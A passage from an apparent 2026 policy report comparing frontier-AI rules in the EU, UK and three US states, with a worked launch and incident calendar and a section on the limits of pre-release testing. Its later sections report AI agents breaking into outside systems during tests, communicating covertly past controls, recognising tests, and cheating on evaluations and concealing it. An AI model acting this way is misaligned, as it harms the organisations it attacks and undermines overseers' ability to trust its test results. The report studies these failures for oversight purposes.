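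Large developers must also register by filing a disclosure statement with the office. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information, and it must publish a list of the companies that have filed, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). A full year of fines would total $365,000, a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The list may be more useful than the fine, because outsiders often do not know how much compute a developer has used and so cannot tell whether the law covers it. The companies on the list also pay for the office's work.

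### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law repeats most of California's definitions and duties and, like New York's law, requires large developers to register. From 2027 they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, according to the National Law Review. This requirement resembles a licence, but a company only has to file information about itself and pay a fee, and the state does not assess its models first.

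The three laws differ mainly in how they check and enforce the shared duties:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Main state body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Registration | No | Yes | Yes |
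| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for breaches of the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that California and New York have no equivalent to Illinois's annual audit requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as part of a wider move from companies' own reports to independent verification. Anthropic supported the requirement and told the local broadcaster WAND that the law would turn leading developers' voluntary practices into a baseline for everyone.

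The auditor's task is set out in Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Each year the auditor must check whether the developer has "substantially complied" with that section. In practice, this means finding out whether the company:

- has published a framework that deals with all ten subjects, and follows it;
- has reviewed the framework and explained any material changes;
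- has published the required report with each new model;
- has sent the state its summaries of risks from internal use;
- has avoided misleading statements and unjustified redactions.

The auditor must describe any material departures from these requirements and recommend improvements. The audit report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The audit does not directly cover the duty to report incidents, because that duty is in a different section, but the auditor can check whether the company followed the incident procedures in its own framework.

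The law gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted documents, but does not mention access to the model. The company may require the auditor to read documents on company premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends state officials the same redacted copy.

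The company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. The law also requires the auditor to have experience with experts in frontier model safety, which will limit the choice of auditors.

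### Why a compliant company can still release a dangerous model

Suppose a company promises in its framework to run a test of 200 biology questions before each release and to apply stronger safeguards to any model that scores above 80%. A new model scores 74%, and the company releases it with its usual safeguards. An auditor confirms that the company ran the test, recorded the score correctly and had the right executive approve the release, so the company has followed this part of its framework.

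The model could still be dangerous if the questions don't cover practical laboratory skills, the 80% threshold is too high, or the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. An auditor with technical expertise may notice these problems, but the law does not require the auditor to repeat the test or judge whether the threshold is sensible.

Conversely, a second company might promise 30 days of outside testing and release a harmless model after 20. An auditor would have to report this if it was a material departure, even though the second company tested its model much more thoroughly than the first. Ambitious promises therefore make a bad audit more likely. Publishing the frameworks gives companies some reason to promise more, because researchers, customers and journalists can compare the frameworks and criticise the weakest.

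A compliance audit can still catch a company that skips its own tests, ignores its own results or leaves its safety staff without authority. Outsiders can rarely detect these failures from public documents. Judging whether the model is safe is a separate task that requires testing the model and deciding how much risk is acceptable.

Two California measures from September 2026 also address outside checks. SB 813 concerns independent organisations that verify AI models, and AB 1405 concerns a state registry of AI auditors. A registry can make qualified auditors easier to find, but the auditors still need a safety standard to apply.

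### The first year of SB 53

It is hard to judge how well SB 53 has worked so far, because much of the evidence is confidential. Anyone can read the frameworks and transparency reports on developers' websites, but incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblowers' reports to the state are exempt from the public records law. The first official reports on incidents and whistleblowers are due from 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymised, combined information. A lawsuit by the Attorney General would be public, but an informal warning might not be.

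Critics had predicted that the law would reveal too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's view that the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles, such as safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It concluded that the law provides "disclosure of intent", whereas managing catastrophic risk requires verified compliance. The principles come from a framework that demands much more than transparency, so a transparency law was likely to score badly.

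Supporters describe the law differently. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which influenced SB 53, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. In November 2026, Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting that approach into practice. They argue that the law lets companies design their own safety practices and empowers government bodies to verify what the companies claim.

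The text of SB 53 fits the critics' description better. State officials can receive and review reports, and the Attorney General can sue, but the law gives neither a specific power to test a model or inspect a company. It relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report, and Illinois's audits will provide only part of the missing verification.

Singer and colleagues do not regard the law as finished either. Almost a year after it took effect, they still list basic choices for California to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" and identify three tasks for the state:

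- *Stronger evaluation.* California needs more capacity to evaluate and assess models. Without it, officials will struggle to tell a good risk assessment from a poor one.
- *Better information about incidents.* The state must make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. The current definition has a large gap, because the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A company could lose its most dangerous model to criminals and have no duty under SB 53 to report the theft until somebody was hurt.
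- *AI that improves itself.* The state must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities grow very quickly. Such a system might do most of its work inside the company, so the confidential summaries of internal risks could be the state's main source of information.

The Carnegie report is mainly a guide for officials, and it does not investigate whether companies obeyed the law. Its contributors know the subject well, but some have since joined organisations with a direct interest in it. One writer now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, another works for Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

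### Should federal law replace the state laws?

Supporters of federal preemption want a national law that overrides the states' rules. Developers sell the same models throughout the country but face an emerging "patchwork" of state laws, with separate registrations, deadlines and regulators (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before Hochul approved the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. Illinois legislators told Capitol News Illinois that they had modelled their bill on the other two states' laws to promote a national standard that the federal government had not provided. The similarity makes compliance easier, since a company can use much the same framework in all three states. SB 53 also lets California accept equivalent federal incident rules in place of its own.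 The states have the better argument as long as Congress offers no replacement, because preemption alone would remove binding duties and leave only voluntary ones. The case for a single law will become stronger if more states add their own audits and definitions, provided that the federal law is at least as demanding as the laws it replaces.

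## What would one model launch and one incident require under each regime?

A hypothetical American company has revenue of $2 billion a year and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. On 1 March 2027 it releases a new model in the US, the UK and the EU. The model is closed, meaning the company doesn't release the weights. It has 500 billion active parameters (the ones it uses to process each token), and the company trained it on 100 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^14) = 3 × 10^26 operations, which is 30 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and three times the threshold in the three state laws.

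To set dates, this section also assumes that the company has never trained a model this large, settles its training plan on 1 July 2026 and starts the run on 1 September with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed in the European Commission's worked example, the run takes about 70 days. It passes the EU threshold on the third day and the American one in the fourth week. On 16 November the company's own staff start using the model.

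### A calendar for the launch

The Code's dates come from the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The calendar marks which steps are voluntary.

- *15 July 2026.* The company must notify the Commission of the planned model, with its estimate of 3.0 × 10^26 operations.
- *12 August.* If it gave notice on the last possible day, it must now have approved its safety framework. The AI Office must have an unredacted copy by 19 August.
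- *1 September.* Training begins, and the company needs a public framework in California. The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) already covers a developer that has started a run and intends to pass 10^26 operations.
- *9 November to 4 December.* The company holds a public call for outside evaluators, in case it finds none and has to test the model alone.
- *From mid-November (voluntary).* The company can ask the US government whether the model is a covered frontier model, and can offer it to CAISI and AISI. No rule sets a date for any of this.
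- *1 January 2027.* The New York and Illinois laws take effect, and the company must have a disclosure statement on file in both states. In New York, a privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.
- *25 January to 19 February.* The company's own team and the outside evaluator test the model for 20 business days.
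- *30 January (voluntary).* A full 30-day US review would begin, if the company has no partners who receive the model before the public.
- *16 February.* California's Office of Emergency Services should receive the first summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, unless the company has chosen another reasonable schedule.
- *1 March.* The model goes on sale. The AI Office must have the Model Report, and the company must publish its summary of the training data. It must also publish a transparency report for the three states.
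- *22 March.* The full Model Report is due if the AI Office allowed the maximum delay and the company sent an interim version at launch.
- *About 1 April.* New York should receive its first summary of internal risks. The company can request a longer interval, but in New York the state office has to agree to it.
- *1 September.* The AI Office should receive an updated Model Report, unless one of the Code's exceptions applies.
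- *1 January 2028.* Illinois's framework duty and its annual audit begin.

If the company declined every voluntary step, it could launch the model without any government official having used it. By then, the Commission would have a compute estimate and a safety framework, and California would have a summary of internal risks. The only tester independent of the company would be the outside evaluator, which the company would have chosen.

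The voluntary tests also have to fit into the same few weeks. A US review that runs from 30 January until the launch leaves AISI little time. If American officials asked to test the model first, as they reportedly did for new models in September 2026, AISI might not get access until customers did. The company could give both governments an earlier version in December, but it might differ from the final one.

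Early access for selected partners would bring several deadlines forward. If they received the model on 15 February, a full US review would have to start on 16 January, and the state transparency reports would be due the same day as the partners' access. If any partner were in the EU, the Model Report could be due then too. The company would have to finish its tests before 15 February instead of on 19 February.

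### The regimes side by side

For this model, the regimes compare as follows.

| Regime | Trigger | Timing | Tester | Access | Publicity | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and Code | More than 10^25 operations and a planned EU release | From the training plan until withdrawal | Company and outside evaluator; the AI Office may also test | Includes the version with the fewest safeguards | Summaries where necessary | Fixes, restriction or recall; fines of up to 3% of turnover, here about $60 million |
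| CAISI | Company's consent | By agreement, before and after release | CAISI | Often a version with reduced safeguards | Usually none | Voluntary changes |
| US review | Cyber abilities above a classified threshold, and company's consent | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Government agencies | Terms unpublished | None | None in the order; export controls remain possible |
| AISI | Company's consent | By agreement, before and after release | AISI | Full access on request, if the company agrees | Some results | Voluntary changes |
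| California | More than 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | From the start of training | Company | No model access for the state | Framework and transparency report | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | As in California, for models in the state | From January 2027 | Company | No model access for the state | As in California, plus a list of registered developers | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
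| Illinois | As in California | From January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Company; the auditor checks compliance | Documents for the auditor | As in California, plus audit reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The EU starts earliest and is the only regime here that can order a recall under AI legislation. The American government could act faster, as it did with Fable 5, but it would have to use export controls or another existing power.

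### Changing one fact at a time

If the company releases the model's weights for anyone to download, its European duties continue, because the Act's exception for open models does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *General-purpose AI models*. The states still require their reports, because they count making a model available for copying or modification as deployment.

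In practice, however, authorities would lose most of their influence on launch day, so tests before release would matter more, including tests of how easily someone could train the safeguards away. AISI could test the model without the company's consent, but only once it was public.

Publishing the model's weights would also end the company's duty under the Code to protect them from theft, and would exempt other companies' less capable models from the same security rules.

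If the company had not signed the Code, it would still owe the Commission its notice in July 2026, and all the duties in Article 55 would still apply. But the Code's dates for the framework and the Model Report would not bind it, nor would the 20 business days for testing. Its only deadline for reporting incidents would be the Act's "without undue delay". Nothing would change in the UK or the US.

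If the company had clearly excluded the EU market from the start, and did not use the model internally in a way that counts as placing it on that market, it would not have to notify the Commission or send it a report. The American and British steps would stay the same, but no remaining regime would require the company to let an outsider test the model before release. The US states only ask it to describe how it uses such testers.

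If the company and its affiliates had $400 million in revenue in 2026, below the $500 million threshold, the company would no longer need a published framework, summaries of internal risks, a disclosure statement or an Illinois audit. It would still have to publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents.

The smaller company could not be fined under New York's or California's law for failing to report an incident. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's fines in its section on duties for all frontier developers, but the text of the law allows them only against large developers.

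The revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a start-up that grew quickly in 2027 could avoid the larger duties until January 2028. A small developer controlled by a large company would still face them. In the EU, the lower revenue would change only the maximum fine. Since 3% of $400 million is $12 million, the fixed limit of €15 million would normally apply.

### An incident in May 2027

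At 9 a.m. on Monday 10 May 2027, the company learns that an agent running on its closed model has broken into a French hospital group's systems and copied patient records. A customer had told the agent to look for weaknesses in the customer's own network, but it went beyond those instructions. As far as anyone knows, nobody is hurt.

The Code sets four deadlines, which depend on the type of harm. Each runs from the moment the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

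- two days, until 12 May, for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days, until 15 May, for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out;
- ten days, until 20 May, for a death;
- 15 days, until 25 May, for serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

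The attack on the hospitals falls under the five-day deadline. If it had also permanently disabled the hospitals' computer systems, the company would probably have only two days. The Code allows more time after a death than after a break-in, possibly because a quick report of a cyberattack can help other targets defend themselves, while it may take longer to establish what part a model played in a death.

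The deadlines apply even if the company only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model played a role in the incident. If it doesn't yet know something that the first report should contain, it must say so in the report. The Code allows the company to report after the deadline only in exceptional circumstances.

The company must then send the AI Office an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. If it files the first report on 15 May, the next is due by 12 June. If it resolves the incident on 30 June, it must send a final report by 29 August with an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. The attack could also require the company to update its Model Report.

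The state deadlines are simpler but apply to fewer events. For a "critical safety incident" that the company discovers at 9 a.m. on 10 May, they are:

- *California:* 15 days, until 25 May, to tell the Office of Emergency Services.
- *New York:* 72 hours, until 9 a.m. on 13 May, to tell the new office in the Department of Financial Services.
- *Illinois:* 72 hours, also until 9 a.m. on 13 May, to tell both the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General, according to the National Law Review.

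All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours, in this case 9 a.m. on 11 May, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In California and New York, this urgent notice goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police, which does not have to be the state office that handles ordinary reports.

The states also count the reporting deadline from different points. California counts from when the company discovers the incident. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) counts from when the company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. A company therefore cannot gain time in New York by delaying its formal conclusion. Illinois also counts from the facts that support a reasonable belief.

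The California and New York reports can be much shorter. They must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly, and state whether it involved internal use of the model. A company may add information later, but neither law sets a schedule for updates or requires a final analysis.

The voluntary testing regimes do not require a report, and neither the UK institute nor CAISI can impose a deadline of its own. The company might have agreed to tell them about incidents, and the hospital group would probably have separate duties under data-protection law.

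### What counts as an incident, and do near misses?

The hospital attack would probably not be a critical safety incident in any of the three states. Their definitions cover four situations:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become reality, which normally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage;
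- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Copying patient records does not by itself cause bodily injury, so the states would have no right to a report unless the attack did enormous damage or the agent deceived the company. If the break-in delayed treatment and harmed a patient, the incident could count as a loss of control that caused injury, and the state reporting deadlines would then apply.

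If the customer had ordered the attack instead, the company would have a good argument that nobody had lost control of the model. Even a patient's death might then fall outside the state definitions, because one death is too few to count as a catastrophic risk. The EU's Code would still require a report, since it covers harm that a model contributed to directly or indirectly, no matter who directed the model.

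The 24-hour rule has a related gap because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and loss of control counts only after someone has been hurt or killed. An escaped agent that threatened a hospital's life-support machines but had not yet injured anyone might not trigger the 24-hour notice. The deception category could fill this gap, but only if the agent had deceived its developer and met the other conditions.

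California defines a critical safety incident more broadly for its whistleblower protections, where the term also covers the theft of a model's weights that leads to property damage or loss. An employee responsible for such risks could therefore work on a theft that counts as a critical safety incident under those protections, even though the company had no duty to report it to the state.

The EU's definition is wider but also unclear on one point. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, summarises Article 3(49) of the Act as covering death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law on fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach is not a separate item on that list, although the Code gives it a five-day deadline. Because the Code also states that the Act's definitions prevail, a company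 could argue that a cybersecurity breach without any of the listed harms is not a serious incident. The argument would be weak in the hospital case, because copying patient records could easily violate EU data-protection law.

No regime sets a deadline for reporting ordinary near misses. The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks. If a near miss suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable, the signatory must reassess its framework and update its Model Report within a "reasonable" time. An incident report can also include near misses if the signatory has found a pattern connected to the incident.

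The state laws do not mention near misses, but their deception category covers some events that cause no harm. For example, a developer could have to report a model that disabled the developer's monitoring. The developer would not have to report an agent that tried and failed to break into a hospital, unless the agent had also deceived the developer.

The public would learn little about any of these reports. California's incident reports are confidential, but state politicians can receive them, possibly without details that companies regard as trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). New York also exempts its reports from disclosure. A critical safety incident in May 2027 would probably appear in both states' summaries from January 2028, without the company's name.

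### Three real incidents from 2026

OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a cyber evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published in August. OpenAI also filed incident reports with the EU's AI Office, but their dates and contents are not public.

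If the Code's five-day deadline applied, OpenAI had until 25 July to report. It is unclear whether it applied, because of the dispute over models still in testing. The Code partly supports the Commission's view, since signatories are expected to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope. OpenAI could also question whether the break-in caused one of the harms in the Act's definition.

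In California, the attack could count only under the deception category, unless it injured someone or did damage on a huge scale. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, which suggests they got round OpenAI's controls. The evaluation was about hacking, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably does not apply. But unauthorised communication is not necessarily deception, and the state would also have to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

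If the attack qualified, and OpenAI discovered this on 20 July, its report to California was due by 4 August. No public record shows whether OpenAI sent one. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and the voluntary federal testing system did not require a report.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal model, and reports that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

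Anthropic told the AI Office about its incidents too, but the date of its first report is not public. The Code's deadline would run from the day Anthropic became aware of each breach, so the gap between April and July does not by itself prove that a report was late. The Act may also have applied differently to the three models. If Opus 4.7 was already on sale in the EU when it broke in, Anthropic would find it hard to argue that the Act did not apply. The Commission's case is weakest for the internal model, especially if it came from a new training run and nobody outside Anthropic used it.

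California probably had no right to a report on any of the three, and there is no public record of one. Real organisations suffered break-ins, but the law requires much more serious harm or evidence of deception. Damage to 15 systems is very unlikely to approach $1 billion, and the tests' faulty set-up does not suggest that the models deceived Anthropic.

An incident in June 2026 involved access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government received a report on 10 September, at least 72 days later. Most of the deadlines would run from when the developer discovered the access, but that date can't be determined from these two dates alone.

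None of the regimes compared here required anyone to tell the Australian government. Reports under the Code go to the AI Office and, where applicable, EU national authorities. If the model was on the EU market, the access might have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. But EU law does not normally protect Australian patients' data, so the Code's fundamental rights category would offer little basis for requiring a report.

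The state laws do not require the harm to happen in the US, but access to a health portal counts only if it leads to bodily injury or meets another of their strict conditions. There is no public record of anyone reporting this incident to the AI Office or California. Australian privacy or cybersecurity law may have imposed separate duties. But a developer could meet every deadline in the American and European AI rules without telling the country whose systems its model had entered.

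## How much can testing before release show under any regime?

Test results may be hard to interpret whether testing is voluntary or required by law. Testers may stop before the model has shown its full abilities. The model may recognise the test, or cheat and get credit for work it did not do. The developer may also change the model after the tests, or may have used it internally for months before they began.

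Testers usually learn more from a model's success than from its failure. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), completing a task sets a lower bound on what a model can do. A failure may mean that the task is too hard for the model, or only that the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools.

### Cheap tests miss abilities

Testers normally limit a model to a fixed number of tokens per task and record whether it succeeds. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 briefing, measured how results changed as that limit rose from low to very high on tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare.

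Models solved about 8% of AISI's short cyber tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. With a limit below 10 million, all of these would have counted as failures. On software engineering tasks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are the best guide to whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI compared the tokens a model used on 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks with the time a skilled person would need for each. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and work lasting weeks would take billions.

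The token limit in a test has a large effect on headline figures. AISI estimates how long a cyber task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For the leading models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the higher limit, so a government that relied on tests with low token limits would underestimate both the current danger and how fast it is growing.

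More tokens do not always help. On a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual allowance. The gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. AISI has tested the link with human working time only in cybersecurity and software, but a different method also supports the cyber result. The testing company Irregular limited a model's steps instead of its tokens and also found that larger allowances produced substantial gains, as the AI Security Institute reported earlier in 2026.

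The Code of Practice requires testers to match the methods of likely attackers, which implies a realistic testing budget, but it gives no figure. Any figure in a law would soon be too low. A better rule would be to continue testing until the score stops rising, and AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on this basis. The obstacle is money, and MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) highlights AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Developers that pay for their own tests and public institutes with small budgets both have a reason to stop early.

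### Models can recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer, or hide a dangerous skill. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly pursue their own goals, measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. A single run cannot show how often other models recognise tests. The measurement also misses any recognition the model did not write down, so the true rate could have been higher.

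Newer evidence is less precise. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its staff observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment, but did not publish a rate. In April, AISI placed an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. The experiment did not measure how often a model would use such clues to change its behaviour.

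Good behaviour is difficult to interpret when a model can recognise that it is being tested. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR took some comfort from this, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect more serious problems. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could be either safer or better at avoiding detection. METR considers it impossible to tell which through traditional testing before release, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

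Conversely, a model can mistake real systems for part of a test. In the cyber tests that led to break-ins in 2026, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the open internet. More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise, but they also make it harder for the model to tell when it could do real harm.

### When a success is really cheating

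METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, staff estimate how long each task would take an expert, give the tasks to the model, and fit a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

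In June 2026 the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies. The model's detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. METR published three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
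|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The middle estimate is so uncertain partly because METR has few long tasks. After METR enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took humans eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

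There is no clearly correct way to score an attempt in which the model exploits a fault in the test. Counting it as a failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task as intended, but a success would give the model credit for finding the fault. In a test of hacking, though, finding the fault may itself be a worrying skill.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. An independent evaluator therefore had to rely partly on the developer's own results, even though OpenAI had given it the final model, a version without the usual restrictions and the model's unedited reasoning.

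Other models cheat too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model in its analysis of cyber tests tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating at 14.1%. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often, so AISI suspected that training methods matter as well as ability.

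Asking a model whether it cheated did not work reliably. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore uses another AI model to search for cheating, and its staff read the records of each test before publishing results on capabilities. AISI warns that faster releases could leave testers too little time for these checks.

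The minimum of five random examples per test in a Model Report would not always reveal the problem either. If a model cheats in 14.1% of its attempts, five random attempts have about a 47% chance (0.859^5) of including no cheating. If they include none, the AI Office would have little reason to ask for more.

### The model changes, and staff may already be using it

A test covers one version of a model with one set of tools. In 2024 the AI Security Institute suggested retesting after significant changes, including the addition of new tools to an unchanged model. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) notes that any British law on testing would have to specify whether it covered only the base model or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access.

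Testing before release can also come too late, because a developer's own staff may use a model for months before customers do. In the imagined launch of March 2027, staff start using the model on 16 November 2026, ten weeks before the full tests begin and fifteen before the launch. During that time the model could write the company's software, help with research or work on its successor. A model that sabotaged this work or escaped the company's control could do serious harm even if it never went on sale. After the incident in its own tests in July 2026, AISI drew attention to this risk from capable agents used in internal research.

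The rules for internal deployment differ:

- *The EU Act.* The Act can apply to some internal use and to risks from development, but it does not clearly require a full test before employees start using a model.
- *The Code of Practice.* Its rule against going ahead with an unacceptable risk also applies to internal use. But the deadlines for the full assessment and the Model Report depend on release, and until then the company can rely on lighter tests.
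- *The voluntary agreements.* No published term of the agreements with AISI or CAISI requires a test before internal deployment. The 30-day US review comes just before release to partners, although a developer could give testers earlier access if it wished.

The Code's written requirements therefore go furthest, but they still leave the most thorough testing until shortly before launch. California receives summaries of internal risks but no access to the model.

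When a company deploys a model internally, someone has to test both the model and whether the company would notice its own agents misbehaving. AISI has begun to do the latter by having specialists try to get past the systems that developers use to monitor models internally. This work can start before a launch date is set, and it tests a protection that has to keep working after the tests end.

### Tests can cause harm

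Testers often remove a model's safeguards and give it powerful tools to find out the most it can do. AISI's July 2026 incident happened in such a test. The institute was comparing two simulated computer networks and ran seven models on them, 122 times in total.

AISI found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to tamper with a public software project and deceive one of its maintainers, but a human reviewer refused the change.

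AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. The investigation has found no resulting real-world harm. The testers had given the agents access to the internet, so the agents did not break out of the sandbox.

The numbers are a poor guide to how often a model would behave like this elsewhere. Most of the actions came from a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, and later agents reused some of what it had left behind. In some runs, the instructions also misled agents into believing that they could not solve the task within its limits. But agents sometimes overstepped even when they had what they needed for an honest solution.

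AISI announced that it would control network connections more tightly, require a specific justification for internet access, and watch tests in real time so that it could block actions outside their scope. It would also check that each task could be solved by the intended route, and search past tests for similar behaviour. By 1 October it had made some of the security changes, but work remained. Later that month it published a separate study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

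Private testing companies have had similar problems. Anthropic traced four incidents to cyber tests built by one outside partner. It then searched its records for signs of internet access and used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that the search had flagged. It found no other cases as serious, although this check relied on Anthropic's own model. According to eWeek, Meta disclosed on 6 August that a faulty set-up at Irregular had let one of Meta's models reach the internet and exploit a weakness in an outside service. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test the month before.

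A law requiring testing would probably lead to more tests, by more organisations, on more capable models, so it would also need to set safety standards for the testers.

### Deeper access also brings security risks

Testers need close access to a model to judge it well, but each form of access adds a risk of theft or carelessness. In a RUSI paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to map these risks with 39 experts from AI companies, testing organisations, government and elsewhere. The paper distinguishes three levels of access. With "black-box" access, a tester can only send the model questions and read its answers. "Grey-box" access adds some internal information and may include permission to fine-tune the model. With "white-box" access, the tester can examine everything, including the weights and the training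 data.

The paper's matrix compares types of access with types of risk. It rates a risk as high if the access is a main route to the harm, medium if it makes the harm noticeably easier, and low if it contributes only a little. These are some of the high ratings:

| What the tester can do | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Question the model | Bypassing its safeguards |
| Read its weights and other internal parts | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
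| Change its internal parts | Tampering; bypassing safeguards; harmful use; access that continues after the test |
| See its training data | Rebuilding its capabilities; accidental exposure |
| Use the computers that run it | Stolen passwords; access that continues after the test |

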